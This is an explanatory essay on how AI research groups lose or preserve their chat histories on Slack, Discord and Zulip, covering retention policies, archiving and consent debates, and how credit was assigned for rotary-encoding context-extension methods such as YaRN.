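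Discord's age checks matter less to research servers. In 2025, Discord began requiring some users in the United Kingdom and Australia to prove they were adults, with a face scan or an identity document, before opening age-restricted channels. Research groups have little reason to age-restrict a channel, so most of their members can carry on as before. The checks may still deter some people from having an account. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users.

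### Slack's free plan, day by day

Slack used to keep a free workspace's messages for as long as the workspace existed, even though members could read only the recent ones. Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* sets out the rules that replaced this policy on 26 August 2024:

- For the first 90 days, members can read and search a message.
- For the next 275 days, Slack hides it. The message reappears if the workspace moves to a paid plan.
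- After a year, Slack may delete it permanently. Deletion is continuous, so each day another day's messages can go, and Slack can't restore them.

The same limits apply to files. A workspace's owner can have messages deleted after 90 days instead of a year, but can no longer keep them past a year.

Suppose a research programme ran on the free plan from 1 January to 30 June 2025, and its members came back 18 months later, at the end of 2026, to write up an experiment they had abandoned.

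| Date | A message from the first day | A message from the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2025 | Becomes hidden | Not yet written |
| 30 June 2025 | Hidden | Readable |
| End of September 2025 | Hidden | Becomes hidden |
| Early January 2026 | Slack may delete it | Hidden |
| Early July 2026 | Probably gone | Slack may delete it |
| End of December 2026 | Probably gone | Probably gone |

The members would have started losing access to their discussions halfway through the programme, and on the last day they could have read only the second half. Paying for an upgrade before the end of 2025 would still have restored everything, but from January 2026 they would have permanently lost about one more day of the programme's discussions every day. By the time they returned, an upgrade would have recovered nothing.

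Shorter projects can have the same problem. The SPAR team that compared sparse autoencoder features in 2024 worked for 88 days, just inside Slack's limit, but published its summary almost two months later, on 7 November. If the team had used a free workspace, it could no longer have read its messages from the first eight weeks by then. Teams often need their old messages most while writing, when someone has to remember why they dropped a method.

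Eligible charities can avoid the limit with a free or discounted Slack upgrade, but a volunteer group with no legal organisation may not qualify.

### Deleted messages and broken file links

Messages can be lost even on Slack's paid plans. Slack keeps everything on these plans by default, but a workspace's owner can set messages to be deleted after a chosen period. Deletions run once a day and are permanent, so an owner who picks the wrong setting may have little time to notice. Pinning or saving a message doesn't protect it. Deleting a channel also deletes its messages, whatever the retention settings.

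Edits can change the record even when no one deletes a message. If a free workspace keeps its messages for a year, Slack doesn't track edits or deletions. A researcher could post a prediction, see the result and change the prediction to match, and the workspace's owner would have no earlier version to compare it with. Marin's researchers avoid this by putting their predictions on GitHub.

Discord doesn't remove messages after a set time, so EleutherAI's members can still scroll back to 2020. But people can delete their own messages, moderators can delete other people's, and administrators can delete a whole channel.

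In July 2020, for example, Leahy warned that he would delete a channel "in the next few days." EleutherAI's published copy of his message no longer shows the channel's name, so readers can't tell what the channel was about. It may have held only votes on the group's name, in which case the group lost little. But members who were away that week had no chance to save anything, and people who joined later couldn't judge whether the contents had been worth saving.

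A file posted in chat can become hard to reach even while the message it was attached to is still there. A graph posted on Discord has its own web address, which people used to paste into websites and GitHub issues. In late 2023, Discord announced that these addresses would soon work outside its service for only about 24 hours, to stop criminals from using the service to distribute malware. Discord renews the addresses automatically in its own app, so members of a server may not notice the change.

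If Ana, from the invented example, had pasted the Discord link to her strange graph into a GitHub issue, the image would have disappeared from the issue the next day, though her colleagues would still have seen it in the Discord channel. She could have kept it in the issue by uploading the image to GitHub. Similarly, a file shared on Slack from Google Drive stays in Google Drive after Slack deletes the message that linked to it.

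### Four days' notice for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many computers. By 2025 its Slack workspace had more than 200,000 members, who wrote tens of thousands of messages a day. For ten years, Slack had given the project a free customised enterprise account. On Monday 16 June 2025, *Changes coming to Kubernetes Slack this week* (Short, 2025) announced on the project's mailing list that the workspace would become an ordinary free one that Friday.

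The project couldn't easily have paid for Slack's Pro plan instead. At the November 2026 price, 200,000 paying users would cost $1.75 million a month, although Slack might not have charged for many of the members.

Kubernetes' *Slack Migration FAQ* (2025) explained that the community's size had strained Slack's systems. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other projects, had received the same notice for its separate workspace. CNCF (2025) instead attributed the change to a recent shift in Slack's business strategy towards large open-source communities. In either case, the volunteers did not cause the change and had no vote on it.

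The administrators had backups of the public channels for the whole time Kubernetes had used Slack, so the downgrade would not have destroyed that history. But the backups were offline and members could not search them, so they would have been little immediate help to a contributor looking for a two-year-old explanation of a bug. CNCF had similar backups but couldn't yet give members copies of individual channels, because it was still working out the privacy and security requirements.

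The backups also left out private channels and direct messages. On 17 June, Berkus told team leaders in *Actions to take before Slack downgrades* (2025) to save their private channels themselves. He recommended Slackdump, an open-source program that copies messages to the user's computer. Team leaders also had to move important pinned files to GitHub or Google Docs. Teams had three days to work out what they would miss. The warning then had to reach other projects that used CNCF's workspace, and OpenTelemetry's *Action Required* (2025) passed it on to that project's contributors.

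Salesforce then reversed its decision. Kubernetes (2025) added a notice to the top of its announcement saying that the workspace would keep its status on 20 June and that nobody needed to hurry to back up private channels. Kubernetes promised more details but gave no reason for the change.

### What Kubernetes did next

CNCF's staff had proposed moving to Discord. They thought it could easily handle a community of that size and had better tools for moderators. In the FAQ, they rejected Matrix, the open standard that Mozilla had chosen, because they doubted it could handle so much traffic. Members were still comparing services a week after the planned downgrade, according to *Week Ending June 22, 2025* (2025), an issue of the community newsletter Last Week In Kubernetes Development.

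Last Week In Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending June 29, 2025* (2025) reported that Salesforce had "postponed" the downgrade and that the discussion about moving was closed. If Kubernetes reopened it, the timetable would be more relaxed. The 9 July meeting notes of Kubernetes' contributor experience group summed up the subject of Slack as "never again :) (For now)".

On 3 September, the group again took up Slack's long-term future, which it planned to discuss with the project's steering committee. It noted that CNCF's staff seemed to be leaning towards staying. It also had to replace some of its Slack bots because changes to the platform would stop them from working by May 2026. The notes up to 22 October record no decision to leave.

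As of November 2026, Kubernetes' *Slack Guidelines* still describe Slack as the community's main platform outside its mailing lists. The administrators publish archives of the workspace when they have time, and the guidelines forbid anyone to connect a backup tool without permission. A contributor who wants a personal copy because of what happened in June 2025 therefore has to ask the administrators or wait for them to publish an archive.

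CNCF now says its own workspace has unlimited history under an agreement between Salesforce and the Linux Foundation, CNCF's parent organisation. This is better than relying on an informal favour, but it still depends on both sides keeping the agreement.

Kubernetes would have survived the downgrade fairly well because it didn't rely on chat for everything. Its contributor experience group makes decisions on a mailing list and GitHub, much as Apache requires of its projects, and Kubernetes also keeps its lists of channels and team members on GitHub. The project could announce the upcoming change to Slack on its mailing list. An AI research group that had planned its experiments and recorded its results only in Slack would have lost access to much more.

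Moving to Discord would have solved the immediate problem, but Kubernetes would still have depended on one company. Discord could introduce a time limit, as Slack did, or a new owner could change its policies, as Freenode's volunteers said happened to them. EleutherAI faces the same risk because, although its code, papers and models are on other services, no other service has the full record of how its members reached their conclusions.

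### Why tangled conversations are hard to separate

Even if a research group keeps every message, later readers may not be able to tell which message a reply answers. For example, Ana writes in a channel that her loss is rising, and a minute later Wen asks how many GPUs she should request for another experiment. Someone replies, "Try halving it." People who were there might know that the reply was about Ana's learning rate, but a later reader could easily think it was advice to Wen.

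Researchers call sorting chat messages into separate conversations "disentanglement". *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Gouravajhala and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of messages from Ubuntu's IRC logs that people had sorted by hand. The set was 16 times larger than all previously released datasets combined, and it was the first to include a step for settling disagreements between the sorters. This step was necessary because even careful readers don't always agree on which message answers which.

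*Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) reports that the data researchers use to train their programs has 67,463 messages in 17,327 conversations, an average of about four messages each. The data they use for testing has another 5,000 messages in 964 conversations.

Kummerfeld and colleagues also used their data to check a collection of conversations that many researchers relied on, and found that 89% of the conversations were missing messages or contained messages from other conversations. A conversation about a bug might therefore lack the message that explained the fix, and someone reading only that conversation would see no sign that anything was wrong.

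Most programs that sort chat messages into conversations work through the messages in order. They mark each message as either the start of a new conversation or a reply to an earlier message, then group the linked messages together. Small mistakes add up, so if a program assigned each message correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of a ten-message conversation right only about 60% of the time.

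Language models have improved at separating overlapping conversations, but the task isn't solved for models small enough to run on a group's own computer. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on the 5,000 Ubuntu messages, using seven measures that included how many conversations it reproduced exactly. With instructions that people had refined by hand, it averaged 57.5. The researchers then had a second model examine its mistakes and repeatedly rewrite either the instructions or the code that laid out the chat. The best version, which changed only the layout, scored 68.7. An older kind of program, trained specifically for disentanglement, still averaged higher.

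Larger models do better. Takada and colleagues cite earlier work in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, substantially outperformed the specialised programs after people improved its prompt. A group could pay to run its chat history through a model like that, but that would mean sending its members' messages to an outside company. Takada and colleagues wanted a small model partly because personal information may need to stay on local machines.

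Late replies are also hard to match to the messages they answer. In the Ubuntu logs, 90% of replies came within 11 messages of the one they answered, and 99% within 49. Takada and colleagues therefore showed their model the previous 50 messages. In a research channel with ten messages an hour, Jonas's reply to Ana, nine hours after her graph, would come about 90 messages later, outside that window. A late reply may be especially valuable in research because its author had time to think or was the first expert to wake up.

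It's easier to tell which conversation a message belongs to on Discord and Slack than it was on IRC, because people can reply to a particular message or open a thread. Jonas replied in a thread, so a program wouldn't have to guess where his message belonged. But many people just type into the channel, particularly when the conversation is moving fast.

### Messages that made sense at the time

Even a correctly separated conversation can be hard to understand, because people in a chat leave out whatever they think the others already know, such as which model they are training or what went wrong yesterday. Sometimes they misjudge what the others know, which causes misunderstandings during the conversation itself. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) examines these misunderstandings in Ubuntu's chat logs and tests whether language models can detect them.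 One small model found many of the difficult passages, but partly because it flagged too many passages overall.

The messages bmk posted about the GPT-Neo crash show how this affects a search. The message with the fix contains the word "segfault" (a crash that happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to), but a second message, which limits the problem to a single Python installation, doesn't. A search for "segfault" could therefore find the fix and miss the second message. A reader who stopped at the search result might change a program that had never had the problem.

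Jokes are even harder for outsiders to recognize. The early April date of bmk's GooseAI announcement and the "Honk!" at the end suggest an April Fools' joke, but the message otherwise resembled the group's real announcements. CoreWeave later gave the name to a real service, so someone searching the server for it today could reasonably conclude that EleutherAI had once become a company.

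## How can chat research be archived, and do its authors consent?

In January 2019, users of Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs, were struggling to find old answers to their questions. Nobody could read their discussions on the chat service Zulip without an account. Rob Lewis, a member, wrote a short program to copy the public channels to an ordinary website. Before spending more time on it, he asked in *Indexing Zulip* (Lewis, 2019) whether anyone objected on privacy grounds.

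Lewis pointed out that the website would show less than any registered user could already see, because it left out email addresses and pictures. He compared it to the public archive of a mailing list. Nobody who replied objected, and about two weeks later he announced that the archive was ready.

### Copying chat to the web

Zulip is fairly easy to archive because each message belongs to a named topic inside a channel. An archive website can show each topic from first message to last, so readers don't have to untangle several conversations, as long as people posted under the right topic.

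Lean's members disagreed about what to include in the archive. Patrick Massot wanted to copy only three channels. Because people also had interesting discussions while reviewing code, Lewis preferred to copy nearly everything, leaving out the channels full of automatic notices. Neil Strickland would rather have moved the questions to a site like Stack Overflow, but Lewis replied that much of the chat was general discussion that wouldn't fit there. Scott Morrison suggested that after a useful conversation, someone could post the question and answer on such a site.

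Lewis had written most of the program on train journeys, and Morrison offered a computer to run it. The Rust community soon used it too, and Zulip's developers adopted a version. The program still needed maintenance. In *Lean Chat Archive* (Rute, 2023), members noticed that new messages had stopped appearing because the maintainers had turned off automatic updates when the files grew too large to keep on GitHub.

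The maintainers also thought Lean needed the copy less by then. Zulip (2022) had introduced a setting that lets anyone read chosen channels without an account, and it sponsors free hosting for many open-source and academic groups. According to Zulip's *Public access option*, visitors can browse and search these channels but can't post or react.

In *Search engine indexing* (Rute, 2024), Jason Rute reported that he couldn't find any of Lean's open channels through Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo, although an outdated copy of them did appear in the results. Lean's maintainers have since updated the copy, most recently in 2026.

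### What the remedies save and cost

| Remedy | What it saves | Who can find it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to a file | Every message the exporter can read | People who have the file | Storing it and deciding who may see it |
| Website copied from chat | Chosen channels, word for word | Anyone with a search engine | Upkeep, and removing messages on request |
| Channels open without an account | Chosen channels, word for word | Anyone who knows where to look | Little work, but the group depends on the platform |
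| Forum | Whatever people post there | Anyone with a search engine | Hosting, moderation and slower replies |
| Decisions in a code repository | Each decision, and its reasons if someone adds them | Anyone with a search engine | A few minutes each time, and the habit of doing it |
| Write-ups | What the authors think is worth keeping | Anyone with a search engine | Hours of the authors' time |

An export is quick to make but of little help to someone looking for an answer, as Kubernetes' offline backups show. A forum solves that problem, but in 2024 the blog post *"stop using Discord" is a very entitled ask* put the cheapest suitable plan for Discourse, a popular forum program, at $100 a month. A group can run Discourse on its own computer instead, but then someone has to maintain it. The last communities the blogger had seen consider Discourse rejected it over price and upkeep.

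As an easier improvement, the blogger recommended that groups staying on Discord keep common questions in a forum channel and run a bot that copies the channel to a website. This would work well for questions like "How do I load a Pythia model?" but would miss Ana's thread about her strange graph, because nobody knew at first that it would end in a useful answer.

A commenter in *The end of community memory?*, on Discourse's own forum, had seen groups on Slack and Discord add wikis, Google Docs or GitHub issues once they realized they needed a long-term record. Earlier discussions stay in the chat unless someone goes back and copies them into the new record.

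Copying a channel preserves wrong guesses and offhand suggestions, but readers have to sort through them. Readers avoid that work with Apache's reports to its mailing lists and Marin's GitHub issues, but the writer decides what to leave out. A research group could reasonably do both, since copying each message takes almost no effort and a write-up can be short if it links to the discussion.

### Using a language model to search the record

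Language models make long, messy archives more useful because they can read them much faster than a person can. The developers of PETSc, a library for solving very large systems of equations, have begun building a system that uses language models this way. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (Smith, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes thirty years of knowledge spread across documentation, mailing lists, GitLab issues, Discord and the developers' own memories. The developers received more than 300 messages in May 2025 alone, and often answered questions similar to ones they had answered before.

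Their system connects a public mailing list to a private part of their Discord server:

1. A user emails a question to the list. A program notices it and copies it to a Discord channel that only PETSc's developers can see. Each email thread becomes a separate post.
2. A developer types a command asking the chatbot for a reply. The chatbot sends the whole thread, including attachments, to a language model.
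3. The draft appears in the post, where every developer can read it and comment.
4. A developer presses one of three buttons. "Send" emails the answer to the list with that developer's name on it, "discard" deletes it, and "revise" lets the developer tell the chatbot what to change.

The developers had good reason to check every answer. In January 2025, they asked ChatGPT about "KSPBurb", a PETSc function they had made up, and it confidently explained what the function did. But users can also message the chatbot privately, and no developer checks those replies.

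To reduce such mistakes, the system gives the model relevant documentation along with the question. One program quickly finds eight passages that may help, and a second compares them more carefully with the question and keeps the best four. Smith and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 37 questions about one part of PETSc. Reviewers scored each answer from 0 (nonsense) to 4 (close to what an expert would write) without knowing how the system produced it.

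With the first program alone, 20 answers scored higher than GPT-4o's unaided answers and three scored lower. With both programs, 25 scored higher and none scored lower. In the end, 33 answers scored 4 and the other four scored 3. Finding and choosing the passages took about one second on average, and the model took nearly ten seconds to write its answer.

These scores are excellent, but the test was fairly easy. The questions were clear and the answers were in official documentation, whereas the developers say real users often begin with a vague question and need several rounds of clarification. The developers also left the mailing list's twenty years of archives out of the system, so the test doesn't show how well a model can find the right answer in an old conversation full of wrong ones. When Smith and colleagues published, they were still testing the chatbot privately and hadn't sent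 any of its answers to the list.

A research server could use the same buttons for write-ups. A model could draft a one-page account of an abandoned experiment from its channel, and someone who had worked on the experiment could correct the draft in a few minutes. Without that correction, the model might report a rejected guess as the result. But making an archive searchable by a model also makes it more useful to people its authors never expected to read it.

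### Two billion Discord messages

In *Discord Unveiled* (2025), Aquino, Bento and 13 colleagues from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil published what was then the largest collection of Discord messages. They wanted to help others study subjects such as moderation, politics and mental health.

The researchers searched Discord's public directory for every combination of up to four letters and numbers, which turned up 31,673 servers, and chose 3,167 of them at random. Between 17 December 2024 and 2 January 2025, they copied the text of every public channel in those servers using Discord's API, the interface through which programs read and post messages. They collected 2,052,206,308 messages from 4,735,057 users, going back to Discord's launch in 2015. Bots wrote more than 364 million of the messages.

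The researchers replaced usernames with invented ones and removed display names. They also ran each user's ID number through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string, and kept 12 characters of the result:

new ID = 12 characters of SHA-256(original ID)

The same person always gets the same new ID, so other researchers can follow someone through a conversation without knowing who it is. The original ID is hard to recover from the new one. But if the researchers used SHA-256 alone, anyone who shares a server with a user could look up that user's Discord ID, run it through the same function, and find all of that user's messages. Adding a secret value to each ID first would prevent this, but Aquino and colleagues don't mention doing so.

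The researchers named each file after the server's real ID, so a reader could identify people even more simply by joining that server, searching for a sentence from the file and seeing who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged a similar risk in their study of VRChat's server, but noted that the risk disappears if the original post does. Aquino and colleagues themselves wrote that no method could guarantee anonymity in such detailed data.

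404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* objected that Discord feels much less public than Reddit or Twitter, and that many of its users are children. Greenhalgh (2025), who had built his research career on similar methods, called them uncomfortably close to surveillance.

Aquino and colleagues said they had followed Discord's API rules and that users had accepted the servers' public status when they agreed to the terms of use. In Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a Discord spokesperson acknowledged the attempt to protect people's identities but said that collecting the data without written permission broke the company's terms. Discord's developer policy had banned such collection since at least 2020, according to 404 Media. Discord wrote the rules, so its objection seriously weakens the researchers' claim to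 have followed them, though it doesn't settle whether the users would have minded.

### Does joining a server count as consent?

According to *Web Scraping for Research* (2024), university ethics boards in the United States usually treat public web content like behaviour in a public place, which researchers can observe without asking permission. But people disagree about what counts as public. Members of an open server know that strangers can read today's messages, but they may not expect a stranger to download ten years of them, or an employer to find one of their wrong guesses on Google.

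Schaffner, Brohn and colleagues surveyed 334 WhatsApp users in the United States for *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024). Of those surveyed, 92.5% said a researcher who joins a group through a link that anyone can find online should tell the members and get everyone's consent before collecting anything. If a single member shared the group's data, 96.1% wanted everyone's consent. This is roughly what happens when a member exports a channel.

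People in a research server might be more relaxed about archiving than the WhatsApp users surveyed, most of whom talked mainly with friends and family. Only 11.7% of those users had ever joined a group through a public link. Even so, the survey is a good reason not to treat an invite link as permission to archive.

Getting permission from everyone is hard, as Hudson and Bruckman (2004) found in *Go Away*. They entered IRC chatrooms under the name "Chat Study" and analysed what happened in 137 active rooms that had moderators. They were thrown out of 29% of the rooms when they said nothing and 63.3% when they announced that they were recording. Offering people a choice about being recorded made no significant difference. Only 4 of the 766 people they invited to opt in did so. Hudson and Bruckman concluded that ethics boards should usually waive the consent requirement for chatroom studies,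 because researchers can't realistically meet it.

Their subjects had about five minutes to respond to a stranger. Lean's members heard from a colleague who wanted to solve a problem they all had, so it isn't surprising that they were friendlier. But only a few people replied to Lewis, and everyone else's silence isn't clear evidence that they agreed.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) covers messages from 105,214 users of an online game platform. It argues that contacting them all later would be impractical and might reveal who they were. Its researchers kept the original data on a computer with no network connection. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) also kept its Discord messages on an isolated machine, and its researchers chose not to publish them. Keeping messages private protects people better than publishing them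 under invented usernames, but other researchers can't check the work.

People who agree to one use of their messages haven't necessarily agreed to others. In April 2025, after a discussion about a dataset made from Lean's Zulip messages, Robin Carlier asked for a clear policy on collecting messages to train AI models. Another member pointed out in *Discussion on Community Policies* (Ballard, 2025) that whoever writes code in the chat decides its licence. When Lewis had asked six years earlier about making answers easier to find, nobody mentioned training AI.

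### Deletion, pseudonyms and limits on copying

Deleting a message on Discord doesn't delete copies that other people have saved. In 2024, a service called Spy Pet was selling access to messages from about 14,000 servers. Discord banned the service's accounts after 404 Media reported on it, but the ban didn't erase any copies customers had already saved. European data protection law lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, with exceptions for some research and archives.

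Even a well-meant archive can keep posts that people have deleted. Lewis planned for his program to add new posts each time it ran, and a program that only adds posts leaves deleted ones in the archive. GitHub, where Lean kept its copy, also stores earlier versions of files. A group can remove deleted posts from the current copy by rebuilding it from scratch every month, but they will remain in earlier versions unless the group stores the copy somewhere that doesn't keep them.

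Each deletion can also damage the research record. If Jonas deleted his suggestion about repeated pages, readers would see Wen test the idea without knowing where it came from. But Jonas's wish to withdraw an old remark should usually matter more than a complete transcript, because Ana can still say in her write-up that someone suggested the idea.

A researcher studying strangers normally hides their names, but a member of a research group may want their name on their work, even if it's a pseudonym. Hudson and Bruckman describe a study of IRC artists in which the researcher kept the artists' online names so that they would get credit for their work. Changing the names may not hide people's identities anyway. Bruckman's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* warns that exact quotations can identify people.

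Platforms also limit copying, though partly to protect their own interests. In May 2025, Slack banned bulk export through its API and the use of the resulting data to train language models. It also limited many commercial apps from outside its marketplace to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages would take about 46 days. The limit does not apply to programs that an organisation builds for its own workspace, so a research group can still write its own archiving bot if it follows the other rules.

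The instructions for AI agents on Lean's Zulip server limit them to five requests in ten seconds. An agent that fetched 100 messages per request could still collect 180,000 an hour, so the instructions also prohibit downloading the server's history in bulk unless the agent's user can prove that the administrators gave permission. An honest agent will comply, but the instructions can't stop anyone else from copying an open channel.

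### A policy for a research server

None of the groups described here has published a complete solution, but a server could combine several things they already do.

- **Notice on joining.** The first page of rules should list who can read the channels, whether the group copies them to the web, and whether anyone may use the messages to train AI models. Schaffner and colleagues point out that people easily miss an announcement in a busy chat, so the group should also put the notice in each channel's description.
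- **Named channels.** Lean publishes a list of more than 80 channels that anyone can read without an account. On Zulip, only moderators and administrators can be allowed to open a channel in this way, according to *Web-public streams* (2022). A research server could open its project channels and leave out social ones.
- **An opt-out.** Members should be able to keep their messages out of the archive at any time, without giving a reason. The archiving program should skip those messages and remove any that their authors delete. An opt-in would be more respectful, but if members responded like Hudson and Bruckman's subjects, the archive would be almost empty.
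- **A write-up for every project.** When a project ends, or nobody has worked on it for a few months, one member should write a page on what the group tried, what happened and why it stopped. The page should go in the code repository or on a blog, and its author should ask before quoting anyone.

The notice can only cover messages people write after seeing it. Discord applies this rule to its new web pages. For EleutherAI, that would leave out all the older discussion, including messages by people who left long ago and may be impossible to reach. Current members could still search the old messages and describe the experiments worth remembering in their own words.

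## Who is credited when an idea begins in a chat or forum post?

Even with a complete archive, the person who first suggested an idea gets credit only if later researchers find the message, recognise it as the source and cite it. In 2023, hobbyists using pseudonyms posted several ways to make language models read longer texts, and large companies were soon using them. Most of the posts are still online, so readers can check who got the credit.

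A model's context window is the amount of text it can use at once. Meta's first LLaMA models could use 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages. Training a new model with a longer window would have cost far more than a hobbyist could afford, so people looked for ways to lengthen the window of existing models.

### How a model keeps track of word order

A language model computes how much one token should affect another by comparing two lists of numbers, a "query" for one token and a "key" for the other. This comparison alone doesn't depend on where the tokens are, so the model would have trouble distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

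Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds a token's position by treating each pair of numbers in the token's list as an arrow on a flat page and turning it by an angle proportional to that position. The comparison between two tokens depends on the angle between their arrows, so the only positional information that matters is the distance between the tokens. For example, the 10th and 13th tokens are turned apart by the same angle as the 110th and 113th.

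The arrows turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. Arrow number d turns by

θ = b^(−2d/D) radians per token

D is the length of the list, d runs from 0 to D/2 − 1, and b is a constant called the base, normally 10,000. In the smallest LLaMA model, D is 128. Its fastest arrow turns 57° per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens, which helps the model put neighbouring words in order. Its slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn, so it can help distinguish distant parts of a text.

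Jianlin Su developed rotary encoding in a series of Chinese blog posts, then wrote a paper about it with colleagues. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) explained it in English because the method was popular in some Chinese research circles but little known elsewhere. Eight members signed the post, which also reported tests of their own. Models with about 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.173 with rotary encoding and 2.240 with the method used in GPT-3.

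EleutherAI members ended their post about rotary encoding with separate citations for Su's paper and their own explanation, and also listed Su's original posts in Chinese. A reader who learned about the method from EleutherAI could therefore easily credit Su, who invented it. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA all used rotary encoding, though this doesn't show that Google or Meta heard about it from EleutherAI.

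### The same idea at Meta and on a hobbyist's blog

If a text is longer than the window, some arrows reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model performs much worse. When Meta's researchers gave the smallest LLaMA model 4,096 tokens, its perplexity rose from about 7 to more than 1,000.

A hobbyist known as kaiokendev found a way round this while training a model called SuperHOT, and described it on a personal blog. It squeezes the longer text into the old range of positions:

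new position = old position ÷ s

The stretch factor, s, is the length of the new window divided by the length of the old one. With s = 4, token 8,000 gets position 2,000, a position the model was trained on. kaiokendev used this scaling to extend a window from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

In June 2023, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta published the same idea in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. They extended the context window of LLaMA models to as many as 32,768 tokens with no more than 1,000 steps of extra training. Without the new positions, 10,000 steps had extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

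The Meta team wrote that they had learned of kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper. They cited it in a paragraph on concurrent work and linked to Reddit and GitHub discussions where others had tried the idea. They also explained that they had added tests on larger models and a mathematical argument for why the method was stable.

The Meta team's account is believable. They had extended models with up to 65 billion parameters, using as many as 128 GPUs, which would have been hard to do as a quick copy of a blog post. They also cited kaiokendev, which gave readers a reason to doubt that Meta was first. A team trying to hide its source would probably have avoided doing that.

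Another hobbyist, emozilla, wanted kaiokendev to have a paper too. In *Work on a paper*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, emozilla suggested writing one together and promised not to publish "without you as an author". kaiokendev replied with an email address, and the public conversation about the paper ended there.

### A formula worked out over lunch

A Reddit user called bloc97 read about SuperHOT and Meta's paper and noticed that dividing every position by s causes a problem because it slows all the arrows equally. With s = 4, the fastest arrow turns only 14° between neighbouring tokens instead of 57°, so the model may be less able to distinguish which token came first.

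In *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, bloc97 proposed leaving the positions alone and changing the base:

new base = b · s^(D/(D−2))

With b = 10,000, D = 128 and s = 4, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest arrow has d = 0, and any base raised to the power 0 is 1, so its speed stays the same. The slowest arrow has d = 63, where the exponents cancel, so it turns at exactly one quarter of its old speed. Arrows halfway between them slow to about half their old speed.

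| Method, with s = 4 | Fastest arrow | Slowest arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Original rotary encoding | 57° per token | One turn in about 54,000 tokens |
| Divide every position by s | 14° per token | One turn in about 218,000 tokens |
| Change the base | 57° per token | One turn in about 218,000 tokens |

The name "NTK-aware" comes from neural tangent kernel theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Other researchers had used the theory to show that networks struggle to learn fine detail if their input contains only slow variations.

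bloc97 worked out the formula during lunch and needed to change only three lines of code. In a test on 40 long prompts, LLaMA's perplexity rose much less than with kaiokendev's method, even though the model had received no extra training. bloc97 didn't have the resources to train a model with the new base, but shared a notebook so that others could try it. The post thanked the people behind SuperHOT and linked to Meta's paper.

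bloc97's method needed a stretch factor of 8 to get the same window that kaiokendev's method gave with 4. A later EleutherAI post reports that changing the base worked better than dividing the positions if the model got no further training, but worse if it did.

### From Reddit to the YaRN paper

emozilla then posted a variation on Reddit that adjusts s as the text grows:

s = the larger of 1 and (current length ÷ original window)

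In a model with a 2,048-token context, a 1,000-token text gets ordinary rotary encoding, and a 4,096-token text gets a scale factor of s = 2. According to the extract in *NLP • LLM Context Length Extension*, emozilla wrote that "a few others" had wondered about the same thing after reading kaiokendev's post.

Next, bloc97 submitted an improved method, "NTK-by-parts", as a pull request to emozilla's GitHub repository. It adjusts each arrow's speed according to how many full turns the arrow makes within the original window. For LLaMA models, an arrow that makes more than 32 turns keeps its speed, one that makes less than one turn slows by the full factor s, and those in between get a mixture of the two treatments.

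In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) combined this with a multiplier on the query-key scores, (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.6 when s is 16. The multiplier concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens. They extended Llama 2 models to 128,000 tokens and reported using a tenth as many training tokens as earlier methods. The paper also fully described the variants that had appeared only in posts and code.

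Bowen Peng, who had posted as bloc97, and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who had posted as emozilla, became the first two authors on a paper with Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole. The paper cites kaiokendev's blog post but doesn't list kaiokendev as an author. The public thread doesn't show whether kaiokendev declined emozilla's offer or the plan changed.

| Change | Who proposed it | Where it first appeared in public |
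|---|---|---|
| Divide every position by s | kaiokendev, and Meta's researchers separately | A blog, and a paper |
| Change the base | bloc97 | Reddit |
| Adjust s to the length of the text | emozilla | Reddit |
| Keep the speed of the fast arrows | bloc97 | A GitHub pull request |
| Combine the last of these with larger scores | Peng, Quesnelle, Fan and Shippole | The YaRN paper |

The programmer cebtenzzre began adding NTK-by-parts to llama.cpp, a program for running models, before the YaRN paper came out at the end of August 2023. The work was in a proposed change called *llama*, which cebtenzzre renamed after YaRN when the paper appeared.

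### Who cited the Reddit posts?

Companies had also started using these ideas. According to the first version of the YaRN paper, Meta's Code Llama changed the base, and Alibaba's Qwen-7B adjusted the stretch factor to the length of the text.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) cites bloc97 by username for the change of base. It calls the adjustable version "a trivial extension" that Peng and colleagues later discussed formally, but doesn't mention emozilla's Reddit post in that passage. Qwen's developers might have thought of the extension themselves, since emozilla wasn't the only person to consider it.

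Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in *Code Llama*. When they describe the method, they compare it with the earlier paper from Meta but don't cite bloc97. In a conference poster, Peng and colleagues treat Code Llama's method and bloc97's as the same method under two names.

This doesn't show that Meta took the idea from Reddit. Rozière and colleagues used a base of one million, but bloc97's formula would have given about 40,900 for their training texts, which were four times as long as Llama 2's window. They also had their own reason for changing the base, which was to reduce the model's bias towards nearby tokens. Researchers who already knew that dividing the positions worked could easily have tried a larger base next.

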